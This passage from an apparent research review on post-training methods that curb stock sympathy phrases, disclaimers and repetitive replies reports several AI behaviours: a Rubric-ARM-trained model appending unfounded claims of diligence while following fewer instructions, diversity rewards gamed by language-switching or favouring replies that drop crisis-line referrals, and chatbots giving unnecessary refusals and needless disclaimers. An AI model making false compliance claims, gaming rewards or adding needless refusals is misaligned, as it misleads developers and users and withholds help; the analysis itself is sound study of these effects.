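| None (original model) | 10 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM, pairs | 17 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM, pairs | 133 | 56 |
| ReVeR, single scores (two versions) | 15 and 23 | 2 and 2 |

The model trained on Rubric-ARM had learned to end answers with a new stock claim of diligence. It followed every instruction on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%. Its score on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to challenging prompts from Chatbot Arena users, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after a correction for style. A developer who looked only at the uncorrected score would have thought the training had succeeded.

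Pairwise comparison itself does not seem to be at fault, since Rubric-RM also compares pairs and its model rarely ended this way. Liu and Wang note that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading. ReVeR's program counts the words regardless of what the answer claims, but counting cannot establish whether a user needed a referral. Liu and Wang also trained each model only once.

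All of these rewards use rubrics. No study from 2026 seems to have trained the same model once on a rubric reward and once on comparisons without a rubric, then compared the style of the answers. It is therefore unknown whether training on comparisons of whole answers produces fewer stock caveats than training on a well-written rubric.

Many researchers have moved toward rubrics for another reason. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that one overall score merges several qualities and hides what the model is learning to imitate. *CDRRM* (2026) therefore writes rubrics by comparing strong answers with weak ones to find what separates them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still compares answers, guided by criteria adapted to the case. Both could help a developer turn an unexplained dislike into a negative rubric item. But Liu and Wang point out that criteria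 drawn from observed answers can miss a fault that all of them share. If both replies to the grieving father open with the same condolence, comparing them can't show what people think of it.

### Designing the comparison

Two samples from the same policy will often contain the same stock sentence, so the developer should choose the answers deliberately. In some pairs, at least one answer should come from a person, from another model with different habits, or from an editor who has removed the stock sentence and changed nothing else.

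The two answers should also match in length. Cutting something useful from the answer with the disclaimer would introduce a different fault, so it's better to add a useful sentence to the plain answer, such as how to hold a trowel without bending a sore wrist. The pair then compares the disclaimer with something else the assistant could have told the user in the same space.

An LLM judge should see every pair in both orders. If it gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the average of 65% is a fairer estimate than either. With human raters, the developer can randomize the order. Both methods correct for a preference for one position, but not for mistakes about the content. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, an answer had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM's judge preferred an answer with 13 to one with 16 in both orders,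 three times out of three.

The developer can make repetition visible by showing the comparer several answers from each model. For example, the comparer might read one model's replies to six unhappy users with different troubles next to the other model's replies to the same users, then choose which assistant to keep. A stock phrase like "leaves a real hole" is easy to notice when it appears in replies about a dead cat, a lost job and a canceled wedding.

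How many replies to show depends on how common the formula is. A reader needs to meet it at least twice to recognize it as a habit. If it appears independently in each reply, the chance of that is:

| Share of replies with the formula | 2 replies shown | 6 replies shown | 12 replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 96% | over 99% |
| 20% | 4% | 34% | 73% |
| 5% | under 1% | 3% | 12% |

Sets of six should therefore expose a dominant script, but for rarer habits, counting them still works better than reading the replies. The judge has to read the six replies together. If a reward model scored each one separately and added up the scores, the larger set wouldn't help, because six copies of a well-liked opening would get six times the credit. The judge also chooses a whole set without identifying which reply to reward, so its choice is easier to use for picking between two saved versions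 of a model than for GRPO.

Nobody seems to have tested this kind of comparison on scripted sympathy. Findeis and colleagues come closest. They compared models' answers to the same 500 prompts pair by pair and added up the results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ran on Chatbot Arena was more enthusiastic than the one Meta released, with a strength of 0.95, close to the maximum. But because the judge saw only one pair at a time, the method could detect constant enthusiasm and still miss whether the model kept expressing it in the same words.

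Whole conversations reveal another kind of repetition. A warning not to drink alcohol belongs in the first answer about certain antibiotics, but not in the next four. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions and list longer dialogues as a gap in their work. Dialogues are harder to compare because the user's third message depends on the assistant's second reply, so two models can't just answer the same transcript. The developer can instead give a simulated user the same problem, facts and temperament for both models, then have people compare the two whole conversations. Someone who has read all five answers about the antibiotic can judge whether the warning came early enough and whether it was repeated too often.

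## Rewarding variety

A diversity reward can discourage repetition without a list of stock phrases. It also scores each answer separately, unlike a choice between two sets of replies. Deciding which differences to reward is hard, because a model can reword the same script indefinitely.

### How preference training narrows answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. One was trained only to imitate examples, and the other was then trained further by reinforcement learning with a preference reward model. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Reinforcement learning made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts slightly more alike. The researchers found no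 meaningful difference in a preliminary test with general instructions, perhaps because their measures of variety suit short texts. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows one model family's fiction through four stages of training, cites several other studies in which tuned models were less varied than their base models.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain why this happens. If training only maximizes reward, a policy that always gives one top-scoring answer is optimal, even when other answers score just as high. With the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, the best policy becomes

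$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference copy uses a sympathetic opening in 30% of replies, and the opening adds 0.2 to the reward, as it did when 55% of raters preferred it. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds of the opening rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, so it appears in 96% of replies. Two openings with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other as in the reference copy, so the penalty doesn't undo old habits. When Kirk and colleagues tried a larger $\beta$, which should have slowed the narrowing, summaries of the same post became even less varied.

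Errors in the reward can start the process when people like several answers equally, because the policy can learn to produce one of them more often. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models agreed less with the average rating when the answers were close in quality.

The same study is better known for measuring how similar models' answers are. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. To compare the answers, the researchers converted them to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a question, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

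Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is 0.1–0.2. But answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

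Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same average, 0.805, within 15 newer models, and 80.5% of those models' metaphors for time included a river. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study collected a human baseline. Current models clearly repeat themselves, but these data don't show how much more they do so than people.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and across turns

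Variety *within a prompt* is how much a model's answers to the same message differ. Users see this only if they ask for another answer. Variety *across prompts* is how much its answers to different messages differ, which a regular user notices over weeks. Variety *across turns* is how much the model changes its approach during one conversation.

A little information theory shows why the difference between the first two matters. Let $M$ be the order of moves in a reply, such as validation followed by advice, and $X$ the user's message. Entropy, written $H$, is 0 bits if every reply has the same order and 2 bits if four orders are equally common. Then

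$$H(M) = H(M \mid X) + I(M;X)$$

The left side is variety across prompts. The first term on the right is the average variety within a prompt, and the second is how much the order depends on the message.

| How the model chooses its moves | Across prompts | Within a prompt | Dependence on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script for everyone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One of four scripts, at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
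| Whichever of the four suits the message | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Choosing a script at random is still formulaic, because the choice doesn't depend on the user's case. The third model always gives the same reply to the same message, and that isn't a fault.

Most diversity rewards compare answers to the same prompt, so they directly increase variety only among those answers. A developer who starts with the first model in the table could easily end up with the second. Users would see less repetition, but the replies would fit them no better.

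Variety across prompts is also harder to measure with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 if one model wrote both and 0.109 if two models did. A model's habits of phrasing hardly affect the score when the subjects differ, although a regular user would notice those habits across subjects.

### Training on rare answers

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes which pairs of answers a policy learns from. Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy to favor one answer over another, often the best of a batch over the worst. DivPO chooses the pair as follows:

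1. Sample a batch of answers to one prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every answer near the top score in one group and every answer near the bottom score in another. A setting called $\rho$ determines how near, as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
3. From the top group, choose the answer that is least like the others.
4. From the bottom group, reject the answer that is most like the others.

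If scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\rho$ is 25%, the top group contains answers scoring at least 0.7 and the bottom group contains those scoring at most 0.3. When $\rho$ is 0%, the method is the same as DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked models to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. In 10,000 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average, the number of different values per attribute was 24% of the number of valid answers. Online training, in which the model keeps generating new examples as it learns, lowered this to 9% with DPO and raised it to 54% with DivPO. For GPT-4o, it was 1%.

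Too much emphasis on rarity reduced quality. In a test with short stories, the reward model's average score was 0.161 for the model without this training, 0.163 with $\rho$ at 10% and 0.153 with $\rho$ at 50%. The 50% setting produced the most varied stories.

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs but include each answer's *deviation* in the training objective, so that the policy learns more from rare, good examples. Deviation is how much an answer differs from all others to the same prompt. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, they calculate it from the distances between embeddings. Two stories with the same plot can therefore count as different because their subjects differ.

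Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples $n$ answers and gives answer $i$ the reward

$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's quality score, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 if a trained classifier classifies answers $i$ and $j as different in meaning and 0 if not. In the paper's example, two of four programming jokes play on the word "bug". Each differs from two of the three other jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores.

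DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives trivial differences full weight, as the wrist example showed. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
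| The same without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for more than half of the AlpacaEval gain over ordinary GRPO and nearly all of the Arena-Hard gain. The diversity reward accounts for almost all of the gain in variety and did not lower quality on these tests. On Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, the win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary GRPO, but the difference could be noise.

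In one of the paper's examples, the replies become more varied but not more suitable. A user asks for the name of one store that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the whole thought process. Before DARLING, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answers "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time adding the kind of explanation the user had declined. The explanations are also similar, and three of the four praise the site's photos.

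### Eight replies, two measures

Suppose someone writes, "I failed my driving test again. That's three times now," and the policy produces eight replies. Here are four of them, and the others follow the same pattern in different words:

| Validation | Paraphrase | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone would be upset." | "Three failures in a row is a lot to carry." | "Try a mock test with a new instructor." |
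| "It's natural to feel deflated." | "You've been through this twice before." | "Ask which faults cost you the pass." |
| "Your frustration makes sense." | "You keep turning up and keep missing out." | "Spend an hour on the roads near the test center." |
| "Of course you're disappointed." | "This was attempt number three." | "Book another date before your nerve goes." |

Li and colleagues tried a word-level measure, the share of a reply's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other replies. No two of the eight replies share a four-word sequence, so each scores 1, the maximum. If $d_{ij}$ instead records whether two replies make different moves or make the same moves in a different order, each scores 0.

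When Li and colleagues trained with the word-level measure, the model's answers were about as good as with DARLING, but it gave only 3.59 different answers per prompt. In mathematics, the model often raised its variety score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Embeddings can also exaggerate variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of each model's variety rose by 66%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two deeper patterns in stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve it.

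Measuring moves is therefore better for scripted sympathy, but it creates a problem for DARLING's formula. All eight replies have a diversity of 0, so every reward is 0. Even if some replies give much better advice, the policy learns nothing until at least one reply uses different moves.

Suppose one of the eight replies instead starts, "What did the examiner mark you down for?" This reply differs from all seven others, while each scripted reply differs from only one. The quality scores below are invented, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, as in DARLING.

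| Reply | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven scripted replies | 0.9 | 1/7 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Question first | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.59 |

Training now favors the question, although the reward model scores it slightly lower. But the question would have won with any quality score above 0.13, so an equally unusual but irrelevant remark could have won too. Adding 0.2 times the diversity to the quality is safer. The question still wins, by 1.00 to 0.93, but a reply this unusual would need a quality score of at least 0.73. When Li and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and added them, variety and quality were nearly as good as with multiplication.

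The reward for asking a question shrinks as more replies ask one. With many samples and DARLING's formula, asking and advising earn the same reward when 47% of replies begin with the question. Training then favors neither, so chance largely determines whether a particular learner gets a question or advice. The quality score has to connect the choice to the learner's message, which it can do only if the reward model scores questions higher when they would help.

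Several methods from 2026 could help produce the first exception. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to mark passages that should be more like a base model's freer writing. Annotators rated its stories more creative than those of the ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains the base model on varied creative writing, on the grounds that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do.

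Other recent work changes the measure of variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which favor sets of dissimilar answers. For two equally good answers with similarity $s$, the basic score is $1-s^2$, so near copies score close to zero. *Diverse, not Short* controls for length when selecting training examples, so that a difference in length isn't mistaken for a difference in content.

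*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that multiplies quality by diversity and, optionally, by distance from a fixed set of reference answers. A developer could fill that set with the old model's replies to other unhappy users. A reply that made the same moves in the same order would then lose reward, even if it differed from the other replies to the same message. This would be a step toward variety across prompts, provided distance is measured by moves instead of words.

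### New moves from turn to turn

Zhan and colleagues, who measured stickiness, the repetition of a tactic from one turn to the next, also trained models to reduce it. Their method, MINT, uses a tagger to label each sentence of a reply with the ten empathy tactics. If $Q_t(k)$ is tactic $k$'s share of the current reply and $P_{t-1}(k)$ its share of the previous one, the novelty of the reply is

$$D_t = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

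MINT caps this number at 5 and adds 0.1 to the count of every tactic to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation, one of paraphrase and two of advice. A new reply with the same counts has a novelty of 0, no matter how different its wording is. A reply with one sentence of validation followed by three questions has a novelty of about 2.0.

The researchers rescaled two scores, one for novelty and one for quality from a counseling reward model, to run from 0 to 1 within each group, then added them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 315 turns from 50 conversations between people. A language model rated empathy from 1 to 5.

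| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for empathy | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing the tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Trained for quality only | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Quality and word-level variety | 4.38 | 0.63 | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
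| Quality and breadth within a reply | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |

Training for quality alone made both models more repetitive, so preference rewards can narrow a conversation as well as the answers to one prompt. Adding a reward for novelty reversed this and slightly raised empathy, though the smaller model ended up exactly as repetitive as before training. MINT improved empathy by an average of 25.3% over the untrained models, but most of the gain came from the quality reward. On both models, listing the previous tactics in the prompt gave the lowest stickiness in the table, but much less empathy than training.

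The last row is the clearest evidence against rewarding variety for its own sake. This reward increased with the number of tactics in a single reply, and the models came to use almost nine of the ten. Empathy fell below the untrained models', and because each reply used nearly every tactic, the next could hardly avoid repeating them. Ratings for self-centeredness rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger. One likely reason is that the ten tactics include sharing a similar experience, which an assistant can do only by inventing one.

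The empathy ratings should be read with some caution. The same judge gave the human supporters 2.90, lower than it gave any model. The MINT models' replies were about eight times as long as the humans', so the judge may partly be rewarding length. The models also continued conversations in which humans had written all the earlier supporter messages, so the test can't show whether the models would keep varying their approach in a real conversation.

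MINT compares a reply only with the one just before it, so a policy that alternated between questions and advice could get a high novelty score every time. The MINT models averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 for encouraging the person to say more, up from about 1.6, so nearly every reply must have done it. This is better than unrequested advice, which fell by more than 40%, but someone in a long conversation might still start to expect the encouragement. Comparing each reply with several earlier ones would make both patterns easier to detect.

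### Where answers should stay the same

Suppose a user mentions thoughts of suicide, and seven of eight replies give the number of a crisis line. If the measure of variety treats those seven as alike, the reply without the number has a diversity of 1 and the others 1/7. Under DARLING's formula, the reply without the number gets the highest reward unless its quality score is less than a seventh of the others'. DivPO, which favors the rarest reply among those with high scores, could also wrongly favor this one if the reward model doesn't penalize the omission enough.

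The developer can prevent this by setting quality to 0 whenever a required warning or referral is missing, so that no amount of diversity earns a reward. Varying the method is harmless when the result is guaranteed separately, as in DARLING's mathematics training, which set quality to 0 for any wrong answer. Accuracy on the first attempt was 3.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and 1.9 points higher for the larger one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

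This rule keeps the warning in the answer but lets its meaning change. If eight people ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, "don't take it without asking your doctor" and "you may want to be careful" are different instructions. A diversity reward could encourage the policy to use both. The developer should remove the required sentences before measuring variety, so that only the rest of the reply affects the score. For messages that suggest immediate danger, turning the diversity reward off is simpler.

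Rewarding variety can also favor factual errors. If all the other answers agree on how long cooked rice keeps, an answer that wrongly says ten days is the most distinctive. None of the experiments with DivPO, DARLING or MINT measured whether safety advice remained consistent. A developer using one of these methods should ask the same safety questions many times before and after training, then compare how often the warning appears and how strongly the model words it.

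## Testing for replacement formulas and lost warnings

Any of these remedies can make a stock phrase rare without making the answers less formulaic. Suppose a developer penalizes replies that open with "I'm so sorry" and then counts how often the new model uses those words. The count will almost certainly be lower, because training targeted that phrase, but it would be just as low if the model had switched to "That's a heavy thing to carry."

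Here are invented counts from 1,000 replies to unhappy users:

| Replies that | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Open with "I'm so sorry" | 620 | 9 |
| Contain "a heavy thing to carry" | 4 | 410 |
| Begin with condolence or validation | 910 | 890 |
| Fit the sympathy template | 700 | 690 |

The first row shows that the remedy removed more than 98% of the formula, but the other rows show that users still get the same script in different words.

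### The before-and-after test

The test has four steps:

1. Give the old and new models the same prompts, with the same settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and count the listed phrases and moves.
2. Search for phrases that have become more common, whether or not they are on a list.
3. Rerun the prompts for which experts have written down a needed warning.
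4. Repeat these steps on real conversations after release, and again with the next model.

For the second step, a program can count how many answers contain each three-word phrase. Adding 1 to every count avoids division by zero, so the increase for a phrase that went from 4 answers to 410 is calculated as 411/5, or about 82 times as common. The developer should also count the phrase in human replies to similar messages. If people use it as often as the new model does, it probably isn't a formula. With 100,000 phrases, some will become more common by chance, so it's safer to search half of the answers and check the results on the other half.

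A new habit, such as ending every answer with an offer of more help, may have no fixed wording. To find it, someone has to read a few dozen new answers in a row or have a language model read them, as Dynalize's proposer did.

Further training might have made a phrase more common even without the remedy, so a phrase that spread is not necessarily a replacement. To check, the developer can train a control copy of the model for the same length of time without the remedy. If the phrase spreads in both copies, the remedy didn't cause it.

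The third step needs a large set of prompts. Even if the model keeps all 200 needed warnings, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of lost warnings is below about 1.5%. Reading the remaining warnings also helps, because the model may have weakened them, for example from "throw the rice away" to "use your judgment with leftovers".

### Blocking phrases or retraining the model

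*Antislop* tests several ways of removing thousands of phrases at once. To find them, the researchers had each model write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of each pattern $p$ by its frequency in human writing:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with the small words removed) was 1,192 times as common. A list of overused phrases drawn from stories applies only to fiction, so a developer testing for caveats would have to build one from answers to ordinary questions.

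The crudest way to block a phrase is to forbid its first token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to where it began, makes its first token less likely and continues from there. With a strength setting $s$ between 0 and 1, the new probability is

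$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

A strength of 1 is a complete ban. At lower strengths, a phrase can survive if the model has no good alternative. For example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. At a strength of 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next-best word, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. That is about 5% as likely, which is below the sampler's cutoff of 10%, so the model still writes "tapestry".

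Keeping text because the model gives it a high probability doesn't separate needed warnings from needless ones. A model that has learned to end every health answer with a disclaimer will also give a high probability to one after a question about cooked rice, so that needless disclaimer could survive as easily as a needed one.

The sampler leaves the model unchanged, so it has to intervene in every answer. This reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

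The researchers therefore also developed a training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example is a text that stops just before a banned phrase would begin. For a story that stops at "Once upon a time, Princess", FTPO makes the next token "Elara" less likely and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely. An alternative stops contributing to training once its score exceeds the banned token's by a set margin, and a penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

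They compared FTPO with DPO, the ordinary preference training that DivPO modifies, using the same examples. DPO raises only one alternative per example and lacks FTPO's margin and separate limits on other tokens. These are the results for Gemma:

| Method | Patterns on the list | Reduction in their use | Writing quality, out of 100 | Variety of vocabulary, original = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
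| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO did even more damage to long stories. With the longest list, the score fell from 51.3 to 26.9, compared with 52.3 for FTPO. The damage included severe repetition, spelling mistakes and incoherence. A developer who checked only the banned patterns would have seen them fall by 81% and might have released the model.

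FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which was more easily damaged. The researchers limited training to the model's final layer and reduced the banned patterns by only 66%. At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern from Gemma's stories and slightly improved the writing. With the longest list, banning first tokens lowered quality to 28.

*Antislop* tests for replacements only indirectly. Its software can analyze a model's output again after the first ban and add newly overused patterns to the list. But the only configuration printed in the paper adds no patterns in later rounds, and the paper doesn't report how many patterns became more common. After FTPO, Gemma's most overused words and phrases were closer to those of human writers than any other tested model's were, and the variety of its vocabulary barely changed. Together, these results suggest that no small group of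 new phrases took over.

Neither measure would detect a script that has only been reworded. If FTPO discouraged "I'm" at the start of a sympathetic reply, the alternatives might include "That" and "Losing", and either word can begin another condolence.

### What followed the old phrases in released assistants

OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant ChatGPT's default model for everyday questions in March 2026, after users complained about formulaic expressions of concern. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, and some canceled their subscriptions over its therapy-speak.

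OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promises fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer defensive or moralizing openings and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The announcement gives no counts for any of these, but it compares answers from the old and new models.

One comparison shows a clear improvement. A user asks for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. The old model's reply begins with a paragraph about what it can't help with and includes an offer to use fictional numbers. The new model's reply begins with questions about the arrow's speed and the distance, then works through an example.

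In another comparison, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", and OpenAI praises the new model for leaving this out. But the new answer still reassures the user. Its first sentence says that people who struggle to date there usually don't struggle "because there's something wrong with them", a later heading is "You might not be the problem", and the conclusion adds "Not a personal failure". Searching for "not broken" would therefore show an improvement that disappears when all unrequested reassurance is counted.

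Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that users had a different complaint after the release, about endings that teased more information, and that OpenAI issued an update to reduce phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe".

OpenAI's own examples suggest that these endings were partly an old habit, not just a replacement for the old openings. Both models end their answers about dating and baseball with an "if you want" line. The habit may have become more common with GPT-5.3, or people may have noticed it more once the openings improved. Two pairs of answers can't settle this, but a developer with saved answers from both models could check in minutes.

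#### A habit that returned in the next model

Testing has to continue even after a successful repair, as the goblin case shows. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the reward for its Nerdy personality, and mentions fell after the company retired that personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its training data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". The company describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become examples for later training, and that training makes the word more common still. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples to break the loop.

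During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A developer should therefore repeat the counts in settings that the training was not meant to change.

Searching for the two known words was not enough either, because further investigation found that the models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI wrote an instruction for its coding assistant, Codex, that covers the whole category. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) quotes it as telling the model not to mention these or "other animals or creatures unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The exception lets the model mention animals when the task involves them, as in software for a zoo.

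#### Bans in system prompts

Anthropic also uses instructions to suppress verbal habits. A February 2026 prompt in *System Prompts*, which covers Anthropic's website and apps, tells Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and not to thank people merely for reaching out. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do. By that reading, Claude had been using these words too often.

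"Honestly" is a minor example of formulaic value-signaling, since it signals honesty without making the sentence more accurate. Words like this may come from the specification, since Claude's constitution discusses honesty and genuine care at length and a model trained on it might learn the vocabulary along with the values. These words may also come from human feedback, if people choosing between answers preferred the ones that sounded sincere.

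Nobody seems to have tested either explanation. Anthropic could train one copy of a model on the constitution and another on a version with these words replaced by synonyms, then compare how often each copy used the original words.

The words are hard to avoid even in the prompts. Sonnet 4.6's prompt bans them but still tells Claude to own its mistakes "honestly". The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 has no ban, and it tells Claude to ask for missing details first only when a request is "genuinely unanswerable" without them. The missing ban doesn't show that training had solved the problem, because Opus is a different model from Sonnet.

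Instructions like these can also distort a before-and-after test. Anthropic doesn't apply its app prompts to customers who build on Claude through its API, so a word might be rare in the app but still common elsewhere. *Antislop* warns that telling a model not to use certain words has limited effect and may make it use them more.

A system prompt can add caveats too. The system prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 include instructions to remind people who ask about law or money that Claude is not a lawyer or financial advisor. If a developer removed such an instruction while retraining the model, a drop in caveats would not show whether the training had worked. Testing the original and retrained models with and without the instruction would separate the two effects.

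### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* tested models from 2022 to 2025 on the same 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The disclaimer rate fell gradually, from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The averages depend on which models the researchers included. The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate among the 2024 models ranged from 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

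The corresponding result for medical images is less reliable. The paper reports an average of 1.05% for 2025, but also rates of 26–69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the type of image. Averaging the four models from that year gives about 10%, still down from 19.6% in 2023.

The study counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and excluded suggestions to see a doctor. Even in 2022, these statements depended little on how dangerous the question was. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Most of the disclaimers that disappeared were therefore probably stock caveats. With images, however, the models added disclaimers more often to high-risk cases, such as suspicious mammograms, than to low-risk ones.

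#### Have needed warnings disappeared too?

Models have dropped disclaimers much more than referrals. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis and colleagues gave 227 real patients' questions to four models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A physician and a psychologist had rated each question's urgency. In 97% of the 908 answers, the models advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

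Their counts also show needed and needless referrals separately. Only 4 of the 160 answers to highly urgent questions lacked a clear referral. But at least 57% of the answers to low-urgency questions included one, although the raters judged that online advice would be enough initially. So in mid-2025, these models' answers still had many more needless referrals than missing ones.

The results are less reassuring for orthodontic questions. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compared 40 answers from each of four chatbots with expert consensus. Coders found safety concerns in 56 of the 160 answers. In 38 of those, the chatbot failed to refer a patient who needed an examination or further evaluation. ChatGPT made this mistake twice, Claude 5 times, Gemini 15 times and Copilot 16 times. This is direct evidence of missing warnings,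 but without results from earlier versions, it can't show that the chatbots ever gave them.

OpenAI measured the share of answers that contained no disallowed content for GPT-5.3 Instant and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. For self-harm, the share fell from 92.3% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 89.5% with GPT-5.3 Instant. For nonviolent illegal behavior, it rose from 83.2% to 92.1%.

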